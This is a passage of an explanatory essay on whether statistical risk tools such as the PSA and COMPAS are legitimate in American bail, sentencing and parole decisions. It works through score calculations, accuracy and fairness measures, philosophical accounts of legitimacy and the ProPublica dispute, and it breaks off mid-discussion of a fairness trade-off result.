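# Procedural and outcome-based accounts of the legitimacy of risk tools in criminal justice

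## How risk tools work and what legitimacy means

A risk tool is a statistical instrument that uses facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, to estimate how likely that person is to reoffend or miss a court date. In the United States, judges consult these tools when setting bail or sentencing, prison officials when assigning security levels, and parole boards when deciding whom to release early. The federal system and nearly every state use them in some form, according to *Risk Assessment*, a guide by the news site The Appeal.

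American courts have relied on risk assessments since at least the 1930s, but for decades these were the opinions of psychologists, social workers and probation officers. A statistical tool replaces these opinions with a formula. Its developers collect records of people whose later conduct they know, calculate how strongly each fact is associated with the outcome, and weight it accordingly. Many states turned away from forecasting risk at sentencing in the mid-1970s, preferring to punish for the offence itself. According to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, the forecasts have come back partly because reformers wanted to lock up fewer people and replace money bail.

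Scholars have argued about these tools in earnest since 2016. *Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 papers and found that the number published rose after two events that year. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that a commercial tool called COMPAS erred differently about Black and white defendants, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State v. Loomis*, allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing. Scholars disagree about whether the scores are good, whether a court or prison has the standing to decide about people in this way, and whether good scores would be enough to give it that standing.

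### From the file to the judge

Suppose police in Boone County, Missouri, arrest a 22-year-old named Owen for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence) and one missed court date from last year. He has no record of violence and has never served time.

Boone County uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points table for people awaiting trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, and more than a hundred counties and cities also use it, according to *Implementing the PSA* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which advises places that adopt the tool. Before Owen's bond hearing, county staff look up nine facts: his age, whether the present charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, any past convictions for misdemeanours, felonies or violence, any past sentence to incarceration, and any missed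 court dates, recent or old. The PSA needs no interview and counts only the adult record, according to the definitions in Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018).

The points themselves are in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a four-page document that anyone can read. Owen's come out like this:

| Fact in the file | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
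| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

The first two totals convert to scores from 1 to 6, where a lower score means a better chance of getting through the pretrial period without trouble. For violence, the court sees only a flag, which requires at least four points. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires that software do the adding and that each report show the person's result on all nine factors beside the three scores. Anyone who has the report can therefore check the addition and notice if a missed court date belongs to someone else with the same name.

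Recommending anything requires a second instrument, a grid that matches pairs of scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that each jurisdiction makes its own grid, usually through a team that includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and staff who work with victims. In Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, scores of 4 for missing court and 5 for new arrest lead to Release Level 3, the strictest of three. At that level, Owen would get reminders of his court dates and have to check in with the county every week.

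If he had turned 23 before the arrest, he would not have received the two points for youth. His new-arrest score would have dropped to 4 and his release level to 2, with a check-in twice a month. A cut-off is the score at which a person moves into a higher risk band or a harsher recommendation. It has this effect wherever it is set, and somebody has to choose where to set it. The City of New Orleans uses the same PSA scores in a grid with five levels, which would put Owen on the fourth.

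The judge makes the final decision and may depart from the scores and the grid. The grid doesn't include detention because statutes determine who is eligible for it, and the grid applies only after a judge has decided on release. The judge should also consider the charge, what the lawyers and any victims say, and the defendant's work, family and housing. These factors can matter a great deal. For example, a person with no record who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low on the PSA, so many local teams add guidance that puts such people on a higher level whatever their scores.

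### COMPAS, and decisions beyond bail

COMPAS differs from the PSA chiefly in how much of its method is public. Northpointe, the private company that built COMPAS and now sells it under the name equivant, has refused to disclose its methods in full, though the questionnaires that staff fill in are public. equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) covers part of a suite with modules for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons and parole. COMPAS also uses a wider range of inputs than the PSA. For example, its scale for missing court includes unstable housing as well as past failures to appear.

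Each COMPAS scale runs from 1 to 10. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) defines 1–4 as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high. The scores rank people against a comparison group, so a 10 means that the person scored higher than roughly nine-tenths of that group, not that the person is nearly certain to fail. If Owen's county used COMPAS, he could check the answers on his questionnaire but could not recalculate his score from them.

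Risk scores can be used beyond bail decisions. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department survey, also covers jail, prison, release, parole supervision and probation. Pennsylvania's parole guidelines combine a rating of the prisoner's readiness with a score from 0 to 54 on a tool called the LSI-R, and the Pennsylvania Code counts 0 to 19 as low risk. Prisons use tools for classification, or assigning people to security levels. Michigan scheduled a pilot of a new classification system for December 1, 2026, in selected men's prisons. A prisoner's level affects freedom of movement, the closeness of supervision and access to things like vocational training (Cartwright, 2026, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*).

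In most of these settings the score is advice that a decision-maker, such as Owen's judge, can set aside. In Louisiana, however, a 2024 law allows only prisoners whom a state tool called TIGER rates as low risk to go before the parole board, ProPublica reported in 2025. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken the classes the board asked of him and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk, so the board never got to consider his case. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) likewise refers to people who cannot get parole consideration "due to their risk assessment score".

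### What it means for a tool to be accurate

In an invented example, a county releases 1,000 people, a risk tool marks 300 of them as high risk, and the county waits to see what happens.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked high risk | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Marked low risk | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of people whom the tool classified correctly. Here that is 150 plus 600 out of 1,000, or 75%. Marking everybody low risk would also be right 75% of the time. The tool does distinguish between higher-risk and lower-risk people, however, since half of its high-risk group reoffended, compared with one in seven of its low-risk group. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, so researchers report other measures.

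Two common measures of a risk tool's accuracy are the false positive rate and the predictive value. Suppose a tool marks 300 people as high risk, half of whom go on to reoffend, and that 750 people in the whole group would not reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend whom the tool marks as high risk, which is 150 out of 750, or 20%. The predictive value is the share of people marked as high risk who do reoffend, which is 150 out of 300, or 50%. Both calculations include the 150 people wrongly marked, but they divide by different totals. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend would want the false positive rate, to know the chance of being marked as high risk anyway, while a judge would want the predictive value, to know how often a high-risk mark is correct.

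Moving the cut-off changes several measures at once. If the county reserved the high mark for the 100 highest scorers, and 60 of them reoffended, the predictive value would rise to 60% and the false positive rate would fall to about 5%. The tool would also miss 190 of the 250 people who reoffended, up from 100. Statistics alone can't determine which cut-off is better, because that depends on how bad it is to hold someone who would have done no harm compared with releasing someone who does harm.

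Researchers also measure how well a tool ranks people without relying on a cut-off, usually with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. When the New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services checked COMPAS scores for people on probation, the AUC was 0.71. Rearrest rates rose from 9.1% among people with a score of 1 to 64.1% among those with a score of 10. The ranking was therefore informative, but more than a third of the people with a score of 10 had no new arrest in the study.

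The names of the bands can make failure sound more likely than it is. The federal courts' pretrial tool sorts people into five levels, and The Appeal notes that fewer than 20% of people on level 5, the highest, pick up a new charge. Similarly, in Boone County, 74% of people with Owen's new-arrest score stay free of arrest, and 71% of people with his other score come to court.

The New York exercise is an example of validation, which means testing a tool's predictions against what happened to people it was not built on, ideally in the place where it is used. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019) reports that the developers of one COMPAS pretrial scale used data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. A county with different police and courts may see different rates. Places that adopt the PSA don't know their own success rates at first and have to collect the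 data as they go. A claim of accuracy is hard to interpret without a description of the test behind it. Michigan's corrections department expects its new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but its announcement did not explain how it got the figure, and "more accurate" could refer to any of the measures above.

In research on risk tools, "reoffended" nearly always means that police made a new arrest. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have committed no crime, so the data reflect policing as well as conduct. Missed court dates are a similarly flawed measure, since some people forget or cannot find childcare.

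### Legitimacy, and three things it is easy to confuse with it

Legitimacy is the moral standing of an institution to make decisions and enforce them on people, including those who disagree. Any court faces the question of whether it has this standing, and using a risk tool raises the question again. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish legitimacy from the question of how a tool treats one group relative to another. In their view, one should ask whether anyone ought to be using a tool for a given purpose before asking whether it is even-handed.

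Legality is different from legitimacy. Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the Louisiana parole law may be unconstitutional because it could lengthen punishment after the fact. Even if the courts upheld the law, Alexander could still ask what gives the state the right to refuse him a hearing because of a number he cannot change, and pointing to the statute would not answer him. In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) counts conformity to law as one dimension of legitimacy, alongside the justification of the rules and the consent of those who live under them.

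Justice is harder to separate from legitimacy, and philosophers disagree about how far the two can be separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys their views. John Rawls holds that legitimacy is the weaker requirement. He thinks just institutions are always legitimate, but a legitimate institution can still be unjust in some of what it does, much as a court keeps its standing after an honest mistake. Philip Pettit thinks a state could be just without being legitimate, because its justice depends on whether the order it imposes is good, and its legitimacy on whether it imposes that order in the proper way. This matters for risk tools because anyone who thinks good results are enough to make a tool legitimate has to reject Pettit's separation.

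Perceived legitimacy is the belief of the people concerned that an institution or decision is rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used the word "legitimacy" in this sense. Perceived legitimacy matters in practice because institutions work badly when people do not accept them. Surveys can measure whether people accept a risk tool, but they do not establish whether people are right to accept it. Defendants might accept a worthless tool because a judge presented it with confidence, or distrust a sound one because of how earlier courts had treated their families.

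### Cake, dice and the criminal trial

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes procedures by how they relate to the right result, which helps to explain why the dispute about risk tools is so hard to settle. When several people want to share a cake equally, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. That person, wanting as much cake as possible, will cut equal slices. The standard of fairness here is independent of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice and thinks it is rare in cases of much practical interest.

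Gambling has no such standard, since no division of the money is right in advance. If the players join freely, nobody cheats and the bets favour no one, then whatever each player holds at the end of the night is fair because of how it came about. This is pure procedural justice, and it applies only if the players actually play. Someone who takes a neighbour's money cannot justify the result by saying that fair bets might have produced it.

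The criminal trial is Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is that the court convicts the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules always produces that result. A court can follow every rule carefully and still convict an innocent person, without anyone being at fault.

Decisions about risk are much like the trial. If the judge releases Owen, he will either come back to court or fail to, so a forecast about him can be wrong, unlike the outcome of a fair bet. No formula or judge can guarantee the right forecast, so people have to choose among procedures that all go wrong sometimes, and they can't judge a procedure by a single forecast, right or wrong. A trial, however, concerns something that has already happened, while a risk score concerns something that may never happen. A judge who detains Owen will not find out whether he would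 have come back.

Rawls's wording leaves open how to choose between trial procedures. He writes that trial rules should serve the search for truth in a way "consistent with the other ends of the law". A reader who cares most about truth will want the procedure that errs least, while another may count the defendant's chance to answer among those other ends. The legal scholar John Morss rejects Rawls's classification and argues that pure procedural justice better captures what people want from criminal justice. If he is right, accuracy is no longer an independent standard for judging the process.

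### Two families of account

On an outcome-based account, using a tool is legitimate because of the accuracy, fairness or social effects of its results. Someone who takes this view would ask whether the PSA in Boone County forecasts better than unaided judges, whether its errors fall evenly across groups, and whether the county now jails fewer people without an increase in crime. Process matters as a means to these results, so secrecy is a problem to the extent that it hides mistakes, and publishing a formula does not make up for worse predictions. Joseph Raz holds a related view in political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that an authority is normally justified when people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgement.

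A procedural account holds that legitimacy depends, at least in part, on how officials reach a decision, justify it and open it to scrutiny. Results can matter too, so a defender of this view can agree that courts should not use a tool that predicts no better than chance. In Owen's case, a defender would also ask whether anyone can tell him why he is on Level 3, whether a body answerable to the public approved the tool and its cut-offs, whether the judge considered him or only people who resemble him on nine facts, and whether he can get a mistaken entry removed before it harms him. Barocas and colleagues observe that public bureaucracies developed protections such as transparency and a chance to challenge and correct decisions because human officials are themselves opaque and prone to error. They see no reason to drop these protections when software takes over part of the work. On the procedural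 account, contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge the inputs, method or use of a score, is part of what makes a decision rightful, and an accurate score does not make up for its absence.

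## The view that better predictions make a tool legitimate

The best-known general form of the outcome-based account is Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis", the view that authority is normally justified when following it helps people act better on reasons they already have. For example, a ship's captain who wants to avoid the rocks is more likely to do so by obeying a harbour pilot. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz defends this "service conception" of authority but concedes that many readers found it implausible.

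In Owen's case, the judge follows the score. Judges already have reason to release people who will come back to court and to hold people who will do serious harm. If they do this better by following the PSA than by trusting their own impressions, Raz's thesis suggests they should treat it as binding, at least where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. The thesis is harder to apply to Owen, because he doesn't follow the PSA, and a person in a cell isn't acting better on his own reasons in any ordinary sense. The thesis therefore gives the judge a reason to defer to a good tool, but it doesn't obviously give Owen a reason to accept the result.

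In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2011) argues that the thesis fails even where it seems to fit, because it offers reasons of the wrong kind. Owen might manage his money better if he obeyed a shrewd cousin, but that wouldn't give the cousin a right to order him about. Similarly, being good at forecasting who will miss court doesn't give anyone the right to lock people up. A defender of risk tools can reply that the law or the constitution already gives the court this right, and that accuracy only bears on how the court should use it. This claim is more modest, because it implies that good predictions help an institution keep its legitimacy but can't create it.

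Richard Arneson makes a bolder claim in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003). He agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government must be democratic, but he thinks procedures such as voting matter only for what they produce. On his account, democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. Arneson was writing about governments, but his standard carries over to a bail court. We would judge a practice by its results over years, compared with those of the available alternatives rather than with an ideal. Wrongly jailing one person because of a risk score would not show that the practice was illegitimate if every other available practice would wrongly jail more people.

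### Judging courts by their output

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) applies this way of thinking to judges. He imagines software that can write legal opinions and asks when courts should let it decide cases. One of his principles is "Consider the Output, Not the Method". He thinks patients should use a program that reliably diagnoses illness, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent, and that the same holds for judging.

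Volokh proposes a test in which a program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same tasks. A panel of experts then grades the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It needn't match the best judge in the country, since most defendants would never have appeared before that judge.

Volokh judges the quality of a legal ruling by whether the written opinion persuades the panel. He sets a different test for findings of fact, and a risk forecast is closer to a finding of fact, because a forecast about Owen can be persuasive and wrong. Volokh also expects that software judges would have to give explanatory opinions as well as results to be credible, so his account treats reasons as part of the output. The philosopher John Tasioulas, however, denies that a convincing text is all a court owes the people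 it judges.

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, calls this general attitude outcome-thinking. In his view, people who consult a professional want a result, such as better health or the end of a dispute, and don't much mind how the professional achieves it.

If a tool's legitimacy depends on its results, it matters a great deal how well judges decide without one. Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony call unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree "noise". Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, collect examples from the courts. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. The same judge's decisions can also vary from day to day. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's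 football team lost a game it was expected to win.

A formula always gives the same result for the same facts, but consistency isn't worth much by itself. A rule of jailing everyone whose surname begins with M would be perfectly consistent. The argument from noise works only if the formula is also reasonably accurate, so formulas and judges have to be compared on accuracy too. The judges' record is again poor. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their forecasts and what had happened was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, note that people in general reason badly about probabilities, and regard missed court dates as hard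 to forecast even for experienced judges.

### Chiao's comparative test

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao turns these comparisons into a test for risk tools. He points out that bail law already requires officials to predict who will miss court or offend, so rejecting a tool leaves those predictions to judges and prosecutors. He therefore thinks we should ask whether the tool is more accurate than the officials it would guide, and whether it adds less racial skew than they do.

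Chiao uses "racial skew" to mean a change in racial composition between the people who enter a stage of the criminal process and the people who come out of it with a given result. If 40% of the people whom police bring to bail court are Black, but 50% of those whom the judges jail are Black, the judges have added ten percentage points of skew. If a tool forecasts at least as well as the judges do, and the group it would jail is 44% Black, it adds only four points and is easy to prefer. If it forecasts better but adds more skew than the judges do, someone has to decide how much extra skew to accept for the better forecasts. Chiao regards that as a moral judgment for the political community, not a technical one.

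By design, the test leaves out skew from earlier stages. If police arrest too many Black residents, a tool that jails people in the same proportions adds no skew of its own, so it passes. Chiao accepts this. He thinks any method of deciding bail will carry some of the earlier unfairness forward, and that even a process with no added skew would not make criminal justice fair. He also calls improving on American criminal justice "a low bar". Passing his test is a reason to prefer the tool to the officials, but someone who thinks both fall below the standard a court must meet could still object to both.

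### The New York bail simulation

Chiao's main evidence that a tool could do better on both counts comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used data on the city's bail decisions from 2008 to 2013 to compare judges with a machine-learning algorithm, which is software that learns from past cases how to make forecasts. Under New York law, judges were supposed to focus on the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers built the algorithm to predict that risk.

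Comparing an algorithm's decisions with judges' decisions is difficult because researchers can observe what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. If the algorithm would release someone whom a judge jailed, there is no outcome to check the forecast against. Substituting the outcomes of released defendants with matching files can make the algorithm look better than it is, because the judge may have jailed the person for something that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In that case, the jailed person was more dangerous than the released defendants used to estimate the missing outcome.

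Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using the differences between lenient and strict judges. In New York, which judge a defendant sees is close to random, so both kinds of judge deal with similar people. An invented example shows how the method works:

| For every 1,000 defendants | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judges | 200 | 800 | 120 |
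| Strict judges | 300 | 700 | 98 |
| Lenient judges, after which the algorithm picks 100 more to jail | 300 | 700 | 80 |

The researcher starts with the 800 people whom the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all in the data. The algorithm ranks them by predicted risk, and the researcher removes the top 100, as if a court had jailed them. In this example, 40 of those 100 missed court, so 80 of the remaining 700 did. The strict judges also jailed 300 people, but 98 of those they released missed court. The algorithm therefore selected its extra 100 better than the strict judges selected theirs, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done.

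The method can show whom to add to the group that lenient judges jailed, but not whom to release from it. Any simulation that releases those people must assume how they would have behaved. The method also tests the algorithm in combination with judges, since the lenient judges have already picked out the first 200 people using everything they could see in court. It is good evidence that an algorithm can improve on the choices judges make at the margin, and weaker evidence about an algorithm working alone.

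In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A city couldn't achieve both in full, because both gains come from the same improvement in prediction. "Crime" here chiefly means missing court, the outcome the algorithm was built to predict, but the researchers found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime.

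They also found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. It still did better than the judges when the researchers required the people jailed to have the same racial composition as the people arrested. That requirement matches Chiao's standard of adding no skew. If the result holds up, a New York court would not have had to choose between accuracy and racial balance as Chiao measures it.

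Later work suggests that not every judge forecasts badly. In a further study of New York, reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The true share could be much higher, but the estimate doesn't establish that a typical judge makes such mistakes. The case for overriding judges would be weaker if a minority of them made most of the errors.

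### Arrests are not crimes

An accurate tool may still predict the wrong thing. Most tools predict new arrests, which reflect policing as well as conduct. Chiao gives the example of drugs: surveys suggest that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates, but Black users are more likely to come into contact with the criminal justice system. A tool trained on drug arrests would rate Black users as riskier even if their conduct were the same. Validation wouldn't reveal the error, because the arrests used to check the forecasts come from the same policing. Predicting arrests more accurately could even make matters worse by sending police and courts back to the people they already watch most closely.

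Ludwig and Mullainathan reply that developers can choose a better target. For example, they can use serious offences, where police have less discretion over whether to arrest, or count convictions instead of arrests. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) describes models built on convictions. The reasoning is that a conviction requires far more evidence than an arrest, so people labelled as reoffenders almost certainly did reoffend. But the data then miss every crime that doesn't end in a conviction, including those that police don't detect.

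Convictions are probably a better target than arrests, but they still depend on officials' decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that in the United States 90–95% of convictions result from a plea bargain, in which the defendant pleads guilty, usually in return for a lesser charge or sentence. Whether a person has a conviction therefore depends partly on what a prosecutor offered. Police also have to find a suspect before a court can convict them, so heavier policing of one neighbourhood will still produce more convictions there.

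Ludwig and Mullainathan also suggest letting the algorithm use race. They imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. An algorithm without access to race has to treat every past arrest as equally informative. One with access could give less weight to the past arrests of minority residents, because those arrests would be less closely related to what happened later. This works if the outcome is something like missing court, which police don't control. But if the outcome is another arrest, half of the new arrests of minority residents will also be false, and the algorithm will learn to predict those too. Using race can therefore correct for bias in the information used to make a forecast, but not for bias in the outcome being forecast.

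This objection applies less to the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues than to most tools, because the simulation predicts missed court dates, which depend less on the police than arrests do. It applies more strongly to sentencing and parole tools, which usually predict rearrest or some other measure of reoffending.

### Aims that the forecast leaves out

Judges may also care about things that no forecast covers. Suppose a judge releases a woman with a high risk score because she is the only carer for two children. If she then misses court, her release counts as a mistake in the data, even though the judge may have foreseen the risk accurately and thought it worth taking. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this problem omitted payoff bias. An algorithm that does better on the one outcome in the data can look better overall only because the data leave out the judge's other aims.

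The problem is more serious at sentencing than at bail. In bail cases, the law requires judges to consider a fairly short list of factors, chiefly whether the defendant will return to court and whether the public will be safe. At sentencing, judges also weigh blame, remorse and what punishment the crime deserves. A forecast of reoffending covers only some of these considerations, which is why Ludwig and Mullainathan think it suits bail better. Even if a tool is equally accurate in both settings, an argument that better predictions justify using it at bail is therefore not enough to justify using it at sentencing.

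Kleinberg and colleagues answered the objection by checking other aims that New York judges might have had. Their algorithm was built to predict missed court dates, but it also did better than the judges on rearrest, violence and racial disparities. This rules out the possibility that judges were accepting more missed court dates in order to prevent violence. It can't rule out aims that nobody measured, such as keeping a parent at home. An outcome theorist can reply that such aims should go into the comparison once someone can measure them. Raz and Arneson don't limit good results to low crime, and an outcome-based account doesn't require a court to count only the outcomes recorded in its database.

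Sometimes a tool predicts the wrong thing. Agencies often use risk scores to decide who gets a place on a support programme, but the people most likely to reoffend aren't necessarily those the programme would help most. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the agency needs an estimate of how much difference the programme would make to each person, which a risk score doesn't provide, however accurate it is.

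### From simulation to courtroom

In a simulation, the court does whatever the algorithm recommends. Real judges can depart from the recommendation, and whether that helps depends on what they know and how well they use it. Suppose Owen's judge learns that he missed last year's court date because he was in hospital. If the judge is right to think that this makes him a lower risk than the score suggests, departing from the score improves the decision. But judges can also misread what they see, for instance by giving too much weight to a defendant's manner. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that researchers haven't yet worked out how to tell when a judge should override a tool. They don't think the answer is to make judges follow it as often as possible.

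In New York, their research centre helped to build a pretrial tool that the city introduced in November 2019. The previous tool had recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%, which nearly eliminated the gap. Better forecasts don't explain the whole change, because the city government also set new cut-offs after estimating how many more people it could release without more of them missing court. The judges then made their own decisions, and released white defendants at a rate three percentage points higher than Black defendants. In some other places, judges returned to their old pattern of decisions within a few years of a tool's introduction.

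Ludwig and Mullainathan admit that risk tools have a disappointing record, citing a review of 19 tools used in American corrections that found their predictions "moderate at best". They blame poor construction, not prediction itself. In their account, developers pick a convenient outcome, ignore the missing data on people who were jailed, and give little thought to how judges will use the result. Developers can do this because vendors know more about their products than the agencies that buy them, and no regulator requires proof that a tool works. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to test a new medicine in controlled trials before selling it.

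This explanation of the failures is plausible and gives outcome theorists a reason not to abandon risk tools, but it also narrows what they can claim. The New York simulation shows what a carefully built algorithm might achieve in one city, but it isn't evidence that a tool another company built differently will work in a county that bought it and never tested it. On an outcome-based account, the county would have no grounds for calling its use of that tool legitimate until it had evidence of good results.

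Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that a bad algorithm is at least easier to repair than a biased person. Uncovering discrimination in hiring takes experiments with made-up job applications, and little has changed in the two decades since researchers published the results of such experiments. An auditor can run thousands of cases through an algorithm and adjust it if the results are unfair, but only with access to it. They also write that when an algorithm has helped to put someone in jail, "it's a complicated black box" is not an acceptable explanation.

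An outcome-based account can treat access and explanation as useful safeguards against error. Only a tool that did not need these safeguards would show whether they matter for any other reason. Suppose independent testers had shown, year after year, that courts using a secret formula jailed fewer people than they could with any open method, with no more crime and no added racial skew. By Arneson's standard, a court that used the formula would be acting legitimately, and a prisoner would have no complaint about legitimacy even if nobody could tell him why he had been selected.

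## The view that a fair spread of errors makes a tool legitimate

A tool that forecasts well overall may still make most of its mistakes about one group. Many people who judge tools by their results therefore want errors to be spread fairly, as well as accuracy. Chiao's racial skew doesn't measure how errors are spread, because it counts everyone a court jails, whether or not they would have reoffended. The dispute over COMPAS, by contrast, was about the people it misclassified.

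### ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method behind *Machine Bias*. The journalists used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the journalists kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records to find new arrests, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

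The analysis covered 7,214 people with two full years of records. It counted any score from 5 to 10 (the medium and high bands) as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
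| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who stayed free of arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. When the journalists allowed for age, sex, past crimes and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

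Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. Its main argument was that a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. Among defendants with such scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so on this measure errors were slightly more common among white defendants. Some works, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, define the "false positive rate" as this share, which reverses the journalists' comparison.

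The company also disputed how the journalists had handled the data. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the journalists included people with shorter records only in an analysis that could account for time. Other critics thought the cut-off was too low, but when the journalists counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly given that rating. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs.

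### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova also explained why moving the cut-off couldn't help. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends. Write PPV for the tool's predictive value and FNR for the share of reoffenders it misses. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly marks pN × (1 − FNR) of them. The predictive value determines how many wrong marks come with these correct ones. If it is 60%, there are 40 wrong marks for every 60 correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong marks for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly marked. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives:

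false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two terms are equal. The first term is larger for the group that reoffends more, so that group must have the higher false positive rate. The only exceptions are a tool that never flags anyone wrongly and one that flags nobody.

In this invented example, the predictive value is 60% and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups:

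| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly marked | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly marked | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

A judge can read a mark the same way for both groups, but among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely as those in Group B to get one.

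Suppose the developers lowered Group A's false positive rate to 17% while still catching 300 of its reoffenders. The tool would then wrongly mark only about 86 people in that group, so marked people would have a 78% chance of reoffending in Group A and still 60% in Group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat marked people from Group A more harshly than those from Group B.

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value for white defendants as for Black defendants, and had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27% under the formula, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Because these figures count arrests, uneven policing may exaggerate the difference between the groups. Better data might therefore reduce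 the conflict, but would remove it only if the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups. The third is that the same holds for people who do reoffend.

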